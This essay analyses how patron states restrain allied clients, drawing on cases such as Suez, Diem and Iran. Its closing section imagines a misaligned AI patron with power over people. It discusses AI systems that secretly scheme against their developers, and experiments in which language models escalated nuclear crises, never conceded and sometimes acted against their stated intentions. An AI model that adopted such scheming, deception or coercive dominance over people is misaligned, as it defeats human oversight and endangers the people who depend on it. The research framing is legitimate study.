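Benson, Bentley and Ray (2013), in *Ally provocateur*, came closer to testing moral hazard by comparing only alliances meant to deter. They found that "revisionist" states, which wanted more than they held, were more likely to start conflicts if their allies had promised unconditional help than if the promise was conditional or there was none. An earlier study had found no such effect, but it grouped conditional and unconditional promises together. The treaty may not be the whole cause, however, since some governments promise unconditional help because they want an ally to be free to provoke the enemy.

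### Why a patron may want a bolder client

A client that fights more readily is also a less attractive target. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, compare an alliance to car insurance, which may make drivers less careful. But an enemy takes a state's alliances into account, while other drivers do not plan their journeys around who has insurance.

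Their model works roughly as follows. An enemy can demand half of a territory worth 100. If the other state refuses, they fight over all of it. The enemy has a 40 percent chance of winning and would suffer war damage of 60, so it expects to lose 20 by fighting. It therefore makes the demand only if it thinks the other state is likely enough to give in. That state would lose 50 by giving in. By fighting, it would lose an average of 40 in territory, plus its own war damage. Only the state itself knows how large that damage would be, and any amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

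Alone, the state fights only if its losses from war would be below 10, so the chance that it will fight is 10 percent. The enemy expects to gain 43 by making the demand (0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 20), so it makes it. If an ally promises aid worth 70 in the event of war, the state will fight if its losses would be below 80, which raises the chance to 80 percent. The enemy now expects to lose 6 by making the demand (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20). The moral hazard, which is the state's greater willingness to fight when it has been promised aid, deters the enemy from making the demand, so there is no war and the ally never has to send the aid.

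The result reverses if the enemy would lose only 20 in a war. The enemy then expects to gain whether its target fights or surrenders, so it makes the demand whatever the ally promises. The promise only raises the chance of war from 10 to 80 percent, at the ally's expense.

In the model, a vulnerable state also has some leverage. Suppose two states promise to help each other, and the alliance deters attacks on the first but nothing can deter attacks on the second. The second state gives up nothing by making its promise, because it never has to keep it. The first state gains a great deal from that promise, and in return it must promise help that it may have to send.

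But the protected state in this model can only respond to threats, while the client in the first example could start a quarrel. The model therefore explains why a patron might want its client to be stubborn under attack, but not why it might want the client to be provocative. Real clients can use the same promise of protection both to resist attacks and to provoke quarrels.

### The charge of reckless driving

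The American political scientist Barry Posen made moral hazard a main argument against American alliances in his book *Restraint* (2014). He accused some allies of "reckless driving", or challenging stronger neighbours because they expected Washington to rescue them. In a 2013 article, he gave the example of Chen Shui-bian, Taiwan's president from 2000 to 2008, whose talk of independence angered Beijing and went against American policy. Posen thought Chen would not have taken such risks without American backing. But he acknowledged that no client had yet dragged the United States into an unnecessary war in this way.

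In a 2012 article defending American alliances, Stephen Brooks, John Ikenberry and William Wohlforth replied that patrons can guard against moral hazard. Tongfi Kim had given the main reasons in *Why Alliances Entangle but Seldom Entrap States* (2011). Kim uses the narrow definition of entrapment, which requires reckless conduct by the ally. According to *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026), Kim reasons that the stronger ally can usually prevent entrapment by limiting what it promises, or refuse to fight if prevention fails. The stronger ally may talk about entrapment often simply because it has little reason to fear abandonment.

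Weaker allies have more to fear from entrapment because they have fewer ways to escape it. Kim gives the example of Japan, which worried in the late 1950s that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a war with the Soviet Union or China. Kim relied on treaty terms and case histories, so his work explains why entrapment should be rare but doesn't measure how often it happens.

A patron can also restrain a client by threatening to end the alliance. In *To Concede or to Resist?*, Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014) use a three-player model in which a state under pressure from an enemy listens to its ally because it wants to keep the alliance. Suppose a client would lose 20 by meeting an enemy's demand and 15, on average, by fighting with its patron's help. It prefers to fight. But if its patron advises it to settle, and it would lose an alliance worth 10 by ignoring the advice, its expected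 loss from fighting rises to 25, so it settles. In this case, protection has made the client more cautious. The argument depends on the client believing that it could lose the alliance, and South Vietnam's leaders in the early 1960s did not believe this.

### What counts as entrapment

The most thorough attempt to count cases is Beckley's *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (2015). From a standard list of disputes in which states threatened, displayed or used force, Beckley examined the 188 that involved the United States between 1948 and 2010. He found some sign that an alliance had drawn the country in for only 18 of them, which belonged to five conflicts: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, the Vietnam War, and the interventions in Bosnia and Kosovo.

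Even in those five, Beckley found other important reasons for American involvement, or found that the United States had limited its support for allies. He also counted four cases in which allies kept the United States from escalating, and seven in which the United States restrained an ally or failed to keep a promise. When the United States has gone too far, he mainly blames "self-entrapment", American leaders' habit of defining their interests too broadly.

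The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2016), in *Article Review 52*, objects that this result depends heavily on how Beckley defines entanglement. He counts a conflict as entanglement only if an alliance drags a state into fighting against its national interest. But leaders may come to see keeping commitments to allies as a national interest in itself. American officials argued for fighting in Vietnam partly to preserve their credibility with Japan and NATO. Beckley calls this self-entrapment, because the NATO allies did not want the war. Lind calls it entanglement, because the officials would have had less reason to fight without alliances to protect.

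Lind's definition could add the Korean War, the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis to Beckley's list of entanglements. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson worried about Japan's security and American prestige, and the National Security Council worried about alliances in Europe. Similar fears influenced American decisions in the Berlin and Cuban crises. Even Vietnam is a doubtful case under Kim's narrow definition, because Saigon's weakness did more to bring in American troops than any reckless act. Beckley's list also omits the offshore islands crisis of 1958, although Halperin concluded that Chiang was trying to start a war between the United States and China.

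A patron that wants to know whether its clients behave recklessly should use Kim's definition, but one deciding whether to have alliances at all should also count the wars it might fight for the sake of its reputation. It should also consider how large the wars were, because the five conflicts, though few, include Vietnam, which the political scientist Daniel Drezner called "a pretty big exception".

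A list of American conflicts also leaves out wars that the United States avoided. Suppose clients start 50 quarrels, and their patron joins 5 against its wishes and stays out of the other 45. A list of the patron's conflicts would include only the 5, so it would make clients look better at dragging their patron into war than they are. Lind points out that these missing cases would strengthen Beckley's argument.

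Counts of entrapment also miss any entrapments that patrons avoided by refusing treaties to reckless governments or by making unwelcome concessions, as Eisenhower did to keep Syngman Rhee from wrecking the Korean armistice. A low count could therefore show that these precautions work, and a patron that dropped them because the count was low might find the danger was real. The wars that alliances prevent by deterring enemies are also missing from the record. Brands and Feaver (2017) argue that critics overstate the dangers of alliances partly because the costs are easier to see than the benefits.

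### Georgia in 2008

Georgia is a good test of whether American friendship without a treaty can encourage recklessness. The United States had trained its army, and Georgia had about 2,000 soldiers in Iraq. In April 2008 NATO declared that Georgia would one day become a member, but gave it no formal path to joining. In July, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice publicly supported Georgia on a visit to Tbilisi. By her later account, she also warned President Mikheil Saakashvili in private that nobody would come to his aid if he fought Russia.

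On the night of 7 August 2008, Georgian forces attacked Tskhinvali, the capital of the breakaway region of South Ossetia. Russia sent in its army and defeated them within five days. Georgia's president, Mikheil Saakashvili, said he was responding to a Russian invasion that had already begun. A European Union inquiry, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, concluded in 2009 that the Georgian attack started the open fighting and that international law did not justify it. It also found that Russia had provoked Georgia for years and that its response went far beyond reasonable defence.

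The United States flew the Georgian troops home from Iraq and promised $1 billion in aid, but it did not fight, so Georgia did not entrap it. The war is weaker evidence about moral hazard, because nobody knows how likely Saakashvili thought American help was. He may have given more weight to the public support than to the private warning, in which case American vagueness made him bolder when it should have made him careful. Or he may have thought that Georgia would lose South Ossetia for good if he waited, and attacked without counting on American help.

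### The war with Iran in 2026

The war with Iran is harder to judge because the United States did fight, alongside its client Israel, which had long wanted it to. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites nine days later, shortly before a ceasefire. In January 2026 President Trump threatened to intervene after Iran's government killed large numbers of protesters. American and Iranian negotiators were still meeting in late February, but on 28 February the United States and Israel began a joint bombing campaign and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the region.

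A ceasefire in April did not settle the conflict. On 15 September the House of Representatives voted 220 to 204 to remove American forces from it, as Brian Hudson (2026) recounts in *Alliance Leash*. An official estimate put the Defense Department's costs up to 1 August at about $38 billion.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the strongest support for the idea that Israel drew the United States into the war. On 2 March he told reporters that Washington knew Israel was going to act, expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, and struck first to reduce its losses. By his account, Israel's plans had left the United States no safe way to stay out. Trump contradicted him the next day, saying that if anything he might have forced Israel's hand. Netanyahu dismissed the idea that he had dragged Trump into the war, but said American help was letting Israel do what he had wanted to do for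 forty years.

None of the three was neutral. Rubio needed to show that the United States had faced an imminent threat, because Congress had not authorised the war. Trump did not want to look as if he had followed Israel, and Netanyahu had no reason to embarrass him. Rubio's account also leaves out the possibility that the United States could have stopped Israel. In June 2025, after the ceasefire, Trump had publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home, and it had cut short a planned attack. If the United States could have held Israel back and chose not to, the war is a poor example of entrapment.

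Washington also had its own reasons to attack. Trump had left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 and wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium. He had spent weeks assembling ships and aircraft near Iran, so American forces were not reacting to a last-minute Israeli decision. When he announced the attack, he spoke of Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles and its past attacks on Americans, and he urged Iranians to take over their government.

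The available evidence therefore does not show entrapment in Kim's sense. Israel may still have influenced the decision by persuading Trump that an attack would succeed, or its timing by making clear that it would not wait. A count like Beckley's might miss this case because the United States and Israel have no mutual defence treaty. The American Conservative's *Entangling and Enabling Alliances*, a reply to the debate over Beckley's study, rightly raises the issue of clients as well as formal allies.

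Internal records could eventually show whether Trump would have attacked in February if Israel had agreed to wait. If he would have let the negotiations continue, then Israel played a large part in ending them, even though he also had his own reasons for war.

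## How patrons restrain their clients

Besides conceding to its client or refusing and accepting the risk, a patron can make the client less able or less willing to carry out its threat. Suppose this restraint lowers the probability of the threatened event from p to s, and let K be the patron's loss from imposing the restraint itself. Restraint is the patron's best choice when K + s × C is smaller than both D + F, its loss from conceding, and p × C, its expected loss from simply refusing.

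Suppose a patron would lose 15 by conceding and 100 if the threatened event happened, and refusing leaves a 40 percent chance of that event. Refusing has an expected loss of 40, so a patron with only these two choices concedes. Now suppose it can also limit the client's fuel, at a loss of 5 from ill will. If this cuts the chance to 8 percent, the total expected loss is 13, and restraint is better than conceding. If it cuts the chance only to 15 percent, the total is 20, and the patron still concedes.

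The political scientist Jeremy Pressman argued in *Warring Friends* (2008) that strong states so often fail to restrain weaker allies because superior power matters only if the stronger state is willing to use it. A state is more likely to use its power when its leaders agree with one another, rank the dispute above their other concerns, know what the ally is planning, and have no easier way to protect themselves. Pressman studied six American attempts to restrain Israel between the early 1960s and 1991 and judged three successful, those in 1973, 1977 and 1991.

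This argument becomes circular if one infers the patron's willingness from the result. The 1977 case avoids the problem because the threat is on record. Israel had sent American-made armoured vehicles into southern Lebanon, and President Carter told Prime Minister Menachem Begin that military aid would stop unless they left. Begin withdrew them, but the operation was small, so he gave up little. Kennedy asked for much more in the early 1960s, when he tried to stop Israel's nuclear programme, and he failed. The client's stake in the dispute probably matters as much as the patron's resolve.

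### Warnings and hedged promises

A patron gives up almost nothing by warning a client privately. The warning can restrain the client if it convinces the client it would have to fight alone. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff wanted to strike Egypt and Syria before they attacked. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she expected no American help if Israel fired first.

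A warning works less well if it leaves the client's problem unsolved. In May 1967 President Johnson told Israel's foreign minister that Israel would not be alone unless it decided to go alone. But he could not assemble the naval force he had proposed for reopening the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israeli ships, and Israel attacked ten days after the warning. A warning can also be worded too loosely. In May 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Israel's defence minister, Ariel Sharon, that only an internationally recognised provocation would justify an attack in Lebanon. Sharon could take this as a warning against attacking or as a description of what he needed in order to attack. Israel invaded within two weeks, after gunmen shot its ambassador in London.

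A patron can also write its warning into a treaty by promising help only in some circumstances. Victor Cha argues in *Powerplay* (a 2010 article, expanded into a 2016 book) that control was a main purpose of American alliances in Asia, because Washington feared that Syngman Rhee or Chiang Kai-shek would start a war to strengthen his own rule. An alliance gave Washington something to withhold. Cha thinks the desire for control also led Washington to sign separate treaties instead of building an Asian NATO, since American influence was greatest one to one and small allies in a group could have combined to dilute it. The 1954 exchange of notes, in which Chiang agreed not to attack the mainland without American consent, fits Cha's argument well.

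The sequence of events fits Cha's argument less well. Rhee and Chiang asked for their treaties and Washington hesitated, so control may have been the Americans' condition for granting the treaties rather than their reason. The separate treaties also have other possible explanations. Early in 1951 American officials explored a Pacific pact that would have included Japan, but Australia and New Zealand still feared Japan and would not join one. Rhee did not want to work with Japan either. Christopher Hemmer and Peter Katzenstein argued in 2002 that American officials saw Europeans as members of their own community and did not see Asians that way. None of this rules out the motive Cha proposes, but a patron that wanted a group pact and could not get one would have ended up with much the same treaties.

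### Command and supplies

A patron that commands its client's army can directly reduce the chance that the client attacks, because an order to attack has to pass through the patron's officers. South Korea never invaded the North after 1953, but it had only a few days' supplies of its own and might not have attacked anyway. Command restrains a client only when the patron's officers can see what the troops are doing and are prepared to stop them. On 12 December 1979, allies of General Chun Doo-hwan moved troops from the front into Seoul and seized control of the South Korean army without asking the American general who had operational control of those troops.

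A patron can restrain a client by withholding one essential item. During the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired about forty missiles at Israel, hoping that Israeli retaliation would drive Arab states out of the American coalition. President George H. W. Bush refused to give Israel the electronic codes that would have let its aircraft fly over Iraq without the risk of American pilots shooting them down. He also sent Patriot missile batteries and promised to hunt the Iraqi launchers, which gave Israel less reason to act. Israel stayed out of the war. Washington similarly blocked the equipment that South Korea and Taiwan needed for nuclear weapons. This method fails when the client can buy the item elsewhere or make it itself.

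Supplies are easier to control if the patron has people in the client's country. *Advising War* (Chinchilla 2021) uses archives and interviews to show that American military advisers in El Salvador gathered information on their hosts and influenced them through personal relationships. The United States had very few people in Ukraine who could do this. In 2022 American officials thought Kyiv had agreed to attack towards Kherson first and Kharkiv later, but Ukraine did both at once. Ukraine succeeded, so a patron able to enforce the plan might have made its client worse off.

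### Aid with conditions

When aid is conditional, a client that defies its patron risks losing it, which lowers p. Conditions also limit F, because the client has to do something in return for each further payment. The alternative is inducement, in which the patron gives aid first and hopes that a reassured client will cooperate. Walter Ladwig's *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency* (2016) compares the two approaches in El Salvador's civil war, during which American policy alternated between them. His book *The Forgotten Front* (2017) extends the comparison to the Philippines and South Vietnam.

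| Client and period | Approach | What Washington wanted | What the client did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 1950–1953 | Conditions | Higher taxes, a minimum wage, a reformed army, honest elections | Passed the tax and wage laws, reformed the army and held a much cleaner election in 1951, but did little about land |
| South Vietnam, 1955–1963 | Mostly inducement | A broader government and a clear military chain of command | Very little |
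| El Salvador, 1979–1980 | Conditions | Social reform and elections | Began land reform and promised elections |
| El Salvador, 1981–1983 | Inducement | Continued reform and fewer killings by the army | Too little to satisfy even the Reagan administration |
| El Salvador, 1983–1984 | Conditions | Action against death squads, and a fair election | Sent some officers abroad; killings fell, and José Napoleón Duarte won the presidency |
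| El Salvador, 1984–1989 | Mostly inducement | Further reform | Reform stopped and political violence returned |
| El Salvador, 1990–1992 | Conditions | Peace talks, and trials for the murder of six Jesuit priests | A court convicted a colonel in 1991, and the government made peace in 1992 |

Clients almost always complied when the United States attached conditions and never when it relied on inducement alone, according to Byers's (2018) review of Ladwig's *The Forgotten Front*. Barbara Elias, by contrast, found that clients fully complied with only about a third of requests. But Elias counted all requests, whether or not the patron backed them with pressure, while Ladwig selected disputes in which the client had first refused and the United States then tried to change its mind.

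South Vietnam fits Byers's pattern less neatly than the summary suggests. He reports that Washington imposed conditions on Ngo Dinh Diem only twice and seemed to gain influence both times, but did not keep the conditions in place. Robert Komer writes that in 1961 Washington withheld aid for months and Diem changed very little. Byers and Komer may be using different standards, since Diem issued decrees that he did not carry out.

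El Salvador's rulers probably gave way in 1983 because of Congress, although they had as much reason as Diem to think that Washington would never let them fall. When Vice President George H. W. Bush arrived that December with a secret ultimatum, Congress had just withheld about $19 million in military aid until a court reached a verdict on the guardsmen accused of murdering four American churchwomen. Bush needed to persuade the rulers only that Congress might abandon El Salvador, not that Reagan would. The court convicted five guardsmen the following May.

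The Salvadoran government faced other pressures, so it is hard to trace every change in its policy to American conditions. The peace agreement is especially hard to attribute to them, because the guerrillas had fought their way into the capital in November 1989, showing that the army was not winning, and the Cold War was ending for both sides' foreign backers. The Belfer Center's *Take the Money and Run* also reports less favorable results, with stubborn elites and limited reforms. Ladwig's strongest evidence comes from the repeated switches in American policy within one country, because El Salvador's elite did not change with each switch.

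Conditions on aid can fail because they cover too little of it, are too vague or are too easy to waive, and American aid to Pakistan had all three faults. In an interview for Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016), Ladwig said that in 2009 only about 10 percent of military aid to Pakistan depended on its conduct. In 2011 Congress attached conditions to everything except humanitarian aid, but it worded them so broadly that Pakistan could always claim progress, and President Obama cited national security to avoid suspending the money. Ladwig also thinks that publicly praising a client undermines conditions, because it makes a threat to cut off aid harder to believe.

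### Criticising a client in public

A patron that criticises its client openly can more easily refuse the client's requests later, because its voters and other allies have already heard the reasons. This lowers R, the political damage the leader suffers for refusing, and perhaps C as well. The drawback is that the client's enemy also hears the criticism.

The best recent evidence comes from Dafna Rand's *Why can't the United States end allies' wars?* (2026), which draws on more than 30 interviews with senior American officials about Afghanistan, Yemen, Ukraine and Gaza. Officials who opposed stricter conditions on arms for Israel in 2024 often argued that Hamas raised its demands in the ceasefire talks when Washington visibly pressed Israel. They therefore kept postponing the decision while a deal seemed close, though one of them later doubted that it had ever been close.

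Half-hearted pressure had the drawbacks of coercion but few of its benefits. In the spring of 2024 the Biden administration held back a shipment of large bombs because it opposed an Israeli assault on Rafah, where more than 1.3 million Palestinians had taken refuge. The administration told Israel quietly and did not explain under what conditions it would release the bombs. Netanyahu's office leaked the decision and presented it as an attack on Israel, which put Washington on the defensive.

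Officials disagree about whether the pressure worked. Israel delayed the operation for months and then fought more carefully than it had in Gaza City, and some of those Rand interviewed credit American pressure. But the operation still went ahead, and later strikes killed many people in the zone where civilians had fled. Foreign Affairs' *Trouble with Allies* (2024) notes that the administration had threatened to withhold more weapons if Israel launched a full-scale assault, but never withheld them because it judged that the attack was smaller than that. The threat may have led Israel to limit the attack, or the administration may have found it convenient to call the attack limited so that it didn't have to carry out the threat.

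Blunt messages from top U.S. officials seem to have worked better. After Israeli forces killed World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, Biden made an angry call to Netanyahu, and Rand reports that access for aid improved within hours. A detailed letter from two cabinet secretaries, which became public that October, also brought some improvement. However, Israel could meet these requests without ending the war, and Biden never got it to end it.

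Rand thinks the administration overestimated how much the public and Congress would punish it for standing up to Israel or Ukraine. An experimental study by Osman Sabri Kiratli supports this view, having found strong American support for corrective measures against uncooperative allies, according to *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* in India's World. People may feel differently about a named ally they like, especially once its supporters start campaigning for it.

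### Suez in 1956

The clearest success of economic pressure was against Britain, a junior ally of the United States but hardly a typical client. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Eisenhower warned the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, several times against using force, but Eden hid his plans and went ahead. Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October by secret agreement with Britain and France, which then intervened on the pretext of separating the armies. The warnings had failed, partly because of the deception that Pressman describes.

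The United States then took a ceasefire resolution to the United Nations General Assembly, which passed it by 64 votes to 5. Eisenhower also used Britain's need for dollars and oil to put pressure on it. Traders were selling pounds because they expected a devaluation, and the Bank of England had to spend its dollars to hold the exchange rate. Britain needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, but the American Treasury would not support one. Nasser had blocked the canal with sunken ships and saboteurs had cut a pipeline through Syria, so Britain needed oil from the Americas, but Eisenhower delayed the plan to supply it.

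Britain stopped fighting on 6 November, a day after its paratroops had landed. Washington still wanted the troops out. British reserves fell by $279 million that month, to below the $2 billion that officials in London considered the minimum. On 3 December Britain announced that it would withdraw. A week later the IMF approved about $1.3 billion in immediate and standby credit. The last British and French troops left before Christmas.

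Financial pressure suited the situation unusually well, because Eisenhower only had to refuse to rescue the pound and could end the pressure as soon as Britain complied. He also did not need Britain to win, since the operation was what Washington wanted to stop. In Vietnam, by contrast, a cut in aid would have endangered a war that Washington wanted Saigon to fight. C was therefore small at Suez, and K was modest. Soviet threats and fierce opposition at home also weighed on Eden's government, but they do not explain why Britain, four weeks after the shooting had stopped and still in need of the loan, agreed to leave.

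France had arranged its own IMF credit in October and was less exposed. It wanted to continue but could not without Britain. Israel held out until March 1957, when it left its last positions after Eisenhower threatened to support United Nations sanctions. It still gained a United Nations force on the border and American support for its right to use the Straits of Tiran.

### Replacing the leader

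If one person is the obstacle, a patron may try to remove him. The United States had considered removing Rhee under a plan called Operation Everready. It came closer with Diem after forces under his brother, Ngo Dinh Nhu, raided Buddhist pagodas in August 1963. On 24 August, Washington cabled Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge that Diem had to remove Nhu, and that if he refused, the United States might be unable to preserve Diem either.

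In October 1963 Washington suspended payments for South Vietnam's imports and support for Nhu's special forces. The suspension was meant to press Diem to reform, but the generals had earlier asked for a cut in aid as a sign that Washington would back a coup, so they could read it as encouragement to overthrow him. Lodge also let them know that the United States would not stand in their way. On the morning of 1 November Diem told Lodge that he took Kennedy's suggestions seriously and that it was a question of timing. The generals attacked that afternoon and had Diem and Nhu killed the next day, so it is impossible to know whether Diem would have carried out the suggestions.

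A patron that backs a coup is trying to lower p in the inequality by putting someone more cooperative in charge. The coup in Saigon instead raised both p and C. The new junta was weaker than Diem's government, and another general overthrew it within three months. American officials also felt responsible for what followed. The Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, concluded that American complicity had "heightened our responsibilities and our commitment in an essentially leaderless Vietnam". American troops in the country rose from about 16,000 at the end of 1963 to about 184,000 two years later. Some of that increase might have come anyway, because the insurgents were already gaining ground.

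Replacing a client's leader seems to work best for a patron that is prepared to occupy the country, which is an expensive way to restrain a client. In December 1979 Soviet forces killed Afghanistan's president, Hafizullah Amin, who had ignored Moscow's advice and whom it suspected of turning towards the United States. His successor could not survive without the Soviet army, which stayed for nine years. János Kádár, whom Moscow installed in Hungary in 1956, ruled for three decades with Soviet troops in the country throughout.

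### Whether coercing allies pays

In *Does Coercion Work as a Tool of Statecraft?* (2026), John Deni disputes the common view that coercing allies is ineffective and breeds ill will. His opening example is Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark. President Trump had said the United States needed to own Greenland, and he had not ruled out force or economic pressure. In September 2026 the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that lets Washington increase its military presence there.

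Commentators disagree about whether Denmark or the United States won in the Greenland deal. The Irish Times' *Greenland deal a reward for US bullying* (2026) argues that the deal compromises Danish sovereignty. Chatham House's *Denmark's Greenland deal with Trump is a victory for diplomacy over bullying* (2026) credits Denmark with moving the dispute out of public view and addressing American interests instead of Trump's public demand. By Baldwin's test, only concessions that Denmark would not have granted unasked count as gains from coercion. Otto Svendsen (2026), in *Trump's Greenland Deal*, thinks the United States could have obtained most of the deal without threats. His view is supported by a 1951 agreement that already gave the United States broad military rights in Greenland. Trump did not get ownership of the island.

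The threats may also do harm that doesn't show up in a count of concessions. Tabatabai and Drennan argue in *Understanding Trump's Coercive Foreign Policy* (2026) that coercion weakens the trust that makes allies' promises credible. They also warn in *The Greenland Test* (2026) that Washington may be increasingly alone in a crisis. Allies with no alternative may still help, so only an actual crisis would test that warning.

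Deni and Rand do not really conflict. Rand concludes that Washington put too little pressure on its allies, too late and too quietly, not that pressure fails, and she recommends agreeing on war aims and conditions at the start. They are also writing about different demands. Denmark was at peace and could offer more bases without endangering itself, whereas Israel and Ukraine believed they were fighting for survival. Success with demands that an ally can safely meet is poor evidence about demands on an ally that believes it is fighting for survival.

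Rand's claim that a patron's leverage shrinks as a war goes on holds only while the patron remains committed to the client's cause and the client knows it. Nixon had more leverage over Nguyen Van Thieu in January 1973 than at any earlier point in his presidency because he was ready to sign the Paris peace agreement without Thieu. Trump gained the same freedom to act without the Afghan government by negotiating directly with the Taliban. Both presidents could override their clients because they had decided they could accept their clients' defeat, which followed in both cases.

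## Which forms of leverage would work on an AI patron

An AI patron is a hypothetical case in which people depend on one or more powerful AI systems for electricity, medicine or defence, the systems' aims differ from theirs, and people can get what they want only by bargaining. Some of the methods that worked for client states depend on features that any powerful patron might have, while others depend on the patron being a human government.

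### Published work on bargaining with AI systems

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the fullest formal account. It models people and a moderately powerful AI as two players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would do better if neither did.

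Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, sue and make enforceable contracts. In their model, a single exchange of goods is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 exchanges the total passes 5,000. Peace is then worth more than a successful attack. But mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because neither side wants to hold back if it expects the other to strike.

The calculation also ignores discounting, on the assumption that it would only raise the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, their total value could never pass 3,000. With billions of exchanges a year, the discount on each might be small enough, but the AI would still have to expect to need people for a long time.

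*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose their bargaining power without any attack. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they would have less reason to do so as AI took over the work.

Other recent proposals concern deals in which people are the stronger side. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying AI systems that secretly work against their developers if they admit it and cooperate. According to *linkpost making deals with early schemers*, a system powerful enough to take over would probably refuse. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that AI systems are badly placed to check what people tell them. With an AI patron, people might be the ones who have trouble checking what they are told, since the patron could control much of what they see.

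*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) adds that some deals are possible only while both sides are unsure how things will turn out.

These works are mainly about trade, conflict and trust. We can only infer from the historical cases whether client states' methods would work on an AI patron, except where an experiment tests this.

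### What each method needs in the patron

| What the patron must have | A case and its result | Kind of need |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce attention | Vietnam lost this advantage when China's leaders took notice and invaded in 1979 | Structural |
| A stake in the client's survival | South Vietnam refused most reforms and kept its aid | Structural |
| No cheap substitute for the client | Bosnian Serb officials sabotaged part of a peace deal that Serbia needed them to carry out | Structural |
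| Observers whose opinion matters | Taiwan kept receiving American arms in the 1970s | Structural |
| Internal divisions open to outsiders | Najibullah got the Soviet strikes he wanted in 1989 | Structural |
| An inability to ignore threats | Syngman Rhee got a defence treaty | Structural |
| Rivals who do not collude | North Korea won aid from both Moscow and Beijing | Structural |
| Electoral fear | Chiang Kai-shek's American friends made it look dangerous to recognise Beijing | Human |
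| Guilt | American officials felt responsible for South Vietnam after the 1963 coup | Human |
| Pride | Khrushchev blamed the open border, not socialism, for East Germany's troubles | Human |
| Attachment to past spending | Hard to separate from Washington's other reasons for staying in South Vietnam | Human |

Clients exploit their patrons' inattention, but an AI patron might seldom be inattentive, because it could run many copies at once and assign each client a copy that had read every earlier message. It would still have to use computing power to watch its clients, so it might let small breaches pass when they did too little harm to justify checking. People would gain something from this, but probably not much.

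An AI patron might have a stake in people's survival because it used their work, or because its training had left it with some concern for them. Neither reason would necessarily extend to a particular government. Washington did not want to govern South Vietnam itself, but an AI patron that could run a tax office or a hospital might let the rulers fall and deal with the population directly. In that case, a government that pleaded weakness might protect its people's welfare but not their independence.

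Being hard to replace probably matters most, because several other methods depend on it. If the patron cannot easily do without people's work, it suffers when they refuse to work or their society collapses, and a rival gains by winning them over. If the patron can replace them easily, C (the damage it would suffer) may be small in all three cases.

Complaints of disloyalty give a client leverage only if observers can choose among patrons. An AI patron with many human clients and several AI competitors would have more reason to keep its word to each client than a monopolist, whose clients would have no other patron to turn to. Scholars of reputation already doubt that past conduct is a good guide to a patron's reliability, and observers of an AI patron might have better evidence. If they could inspect how it made decisions, they would learn little from its treatment of one client, and a complaint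 like Taiwan's would carry much less weight.

AI systems built by different companies could have different aims, so a client could seek help from several of them, as clients did with Washington's agencies. Copies of one system would be more likely to share aims, but they might still have different instructions and information. The copy running the ports could therefore give a more favorable answer than the copy running the budget, at least until the two exchanged information.

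An AI patron might be better than a government at resisting threats. A president who swears never to give in may change his mind in a crisis or lose office to someone who will. A system that could prove it would never give in, whatever the loss, would be using Schelling's commitment tactic as the stronger side, and clients would have no reason to threaten it.

Leverage that depends on human needs is harder to judge. An AI patron would have no voters, so R, the political damage from refusing a client, would be zero unless the system answered to somebody, such as an owner or a council of other systems. But it might still have some form of guilt, pride and attachment to past spending, because language models learn from text in which people express all three.

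### How language models have behaved in experiments

The most relevant crisis experiment is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which three language models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model announced an intention and chose an action without seeing its opponent's choice. The action did not have to match the stated intention, and the options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

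No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action they took, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats, displays or strikes. A client that threatened a patron that behaved like these models should expect escalation more often than concessions.

The models wrote as if they worried about their reputations. Claude explained one large escalation by saying that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". American leaders reasoned similarly about Quemoy. But some of Payne's scenarios stated that retreat could cost the models allies, so the concern may have come from the scenario text. The models were also playing rivals trying to win, so the games are weak evidence about how a patron would treat a client it wanted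 to keep.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed when the scenario set a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, mostly because they exploited its restraint, but won six of eight games with a deadline. An AI patron that is patient in ordinary dealings might therefore act very differently in a crisis.

There is less evidence about negotiation. Payne describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, with nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when others exploited them. Payne also cites work on the board game Diplomacy, in which AI systems negotiated impressively but tended to deceive. Neither game has a patron or a client, but the tournament suggests that people's results would depend on which system they faced.

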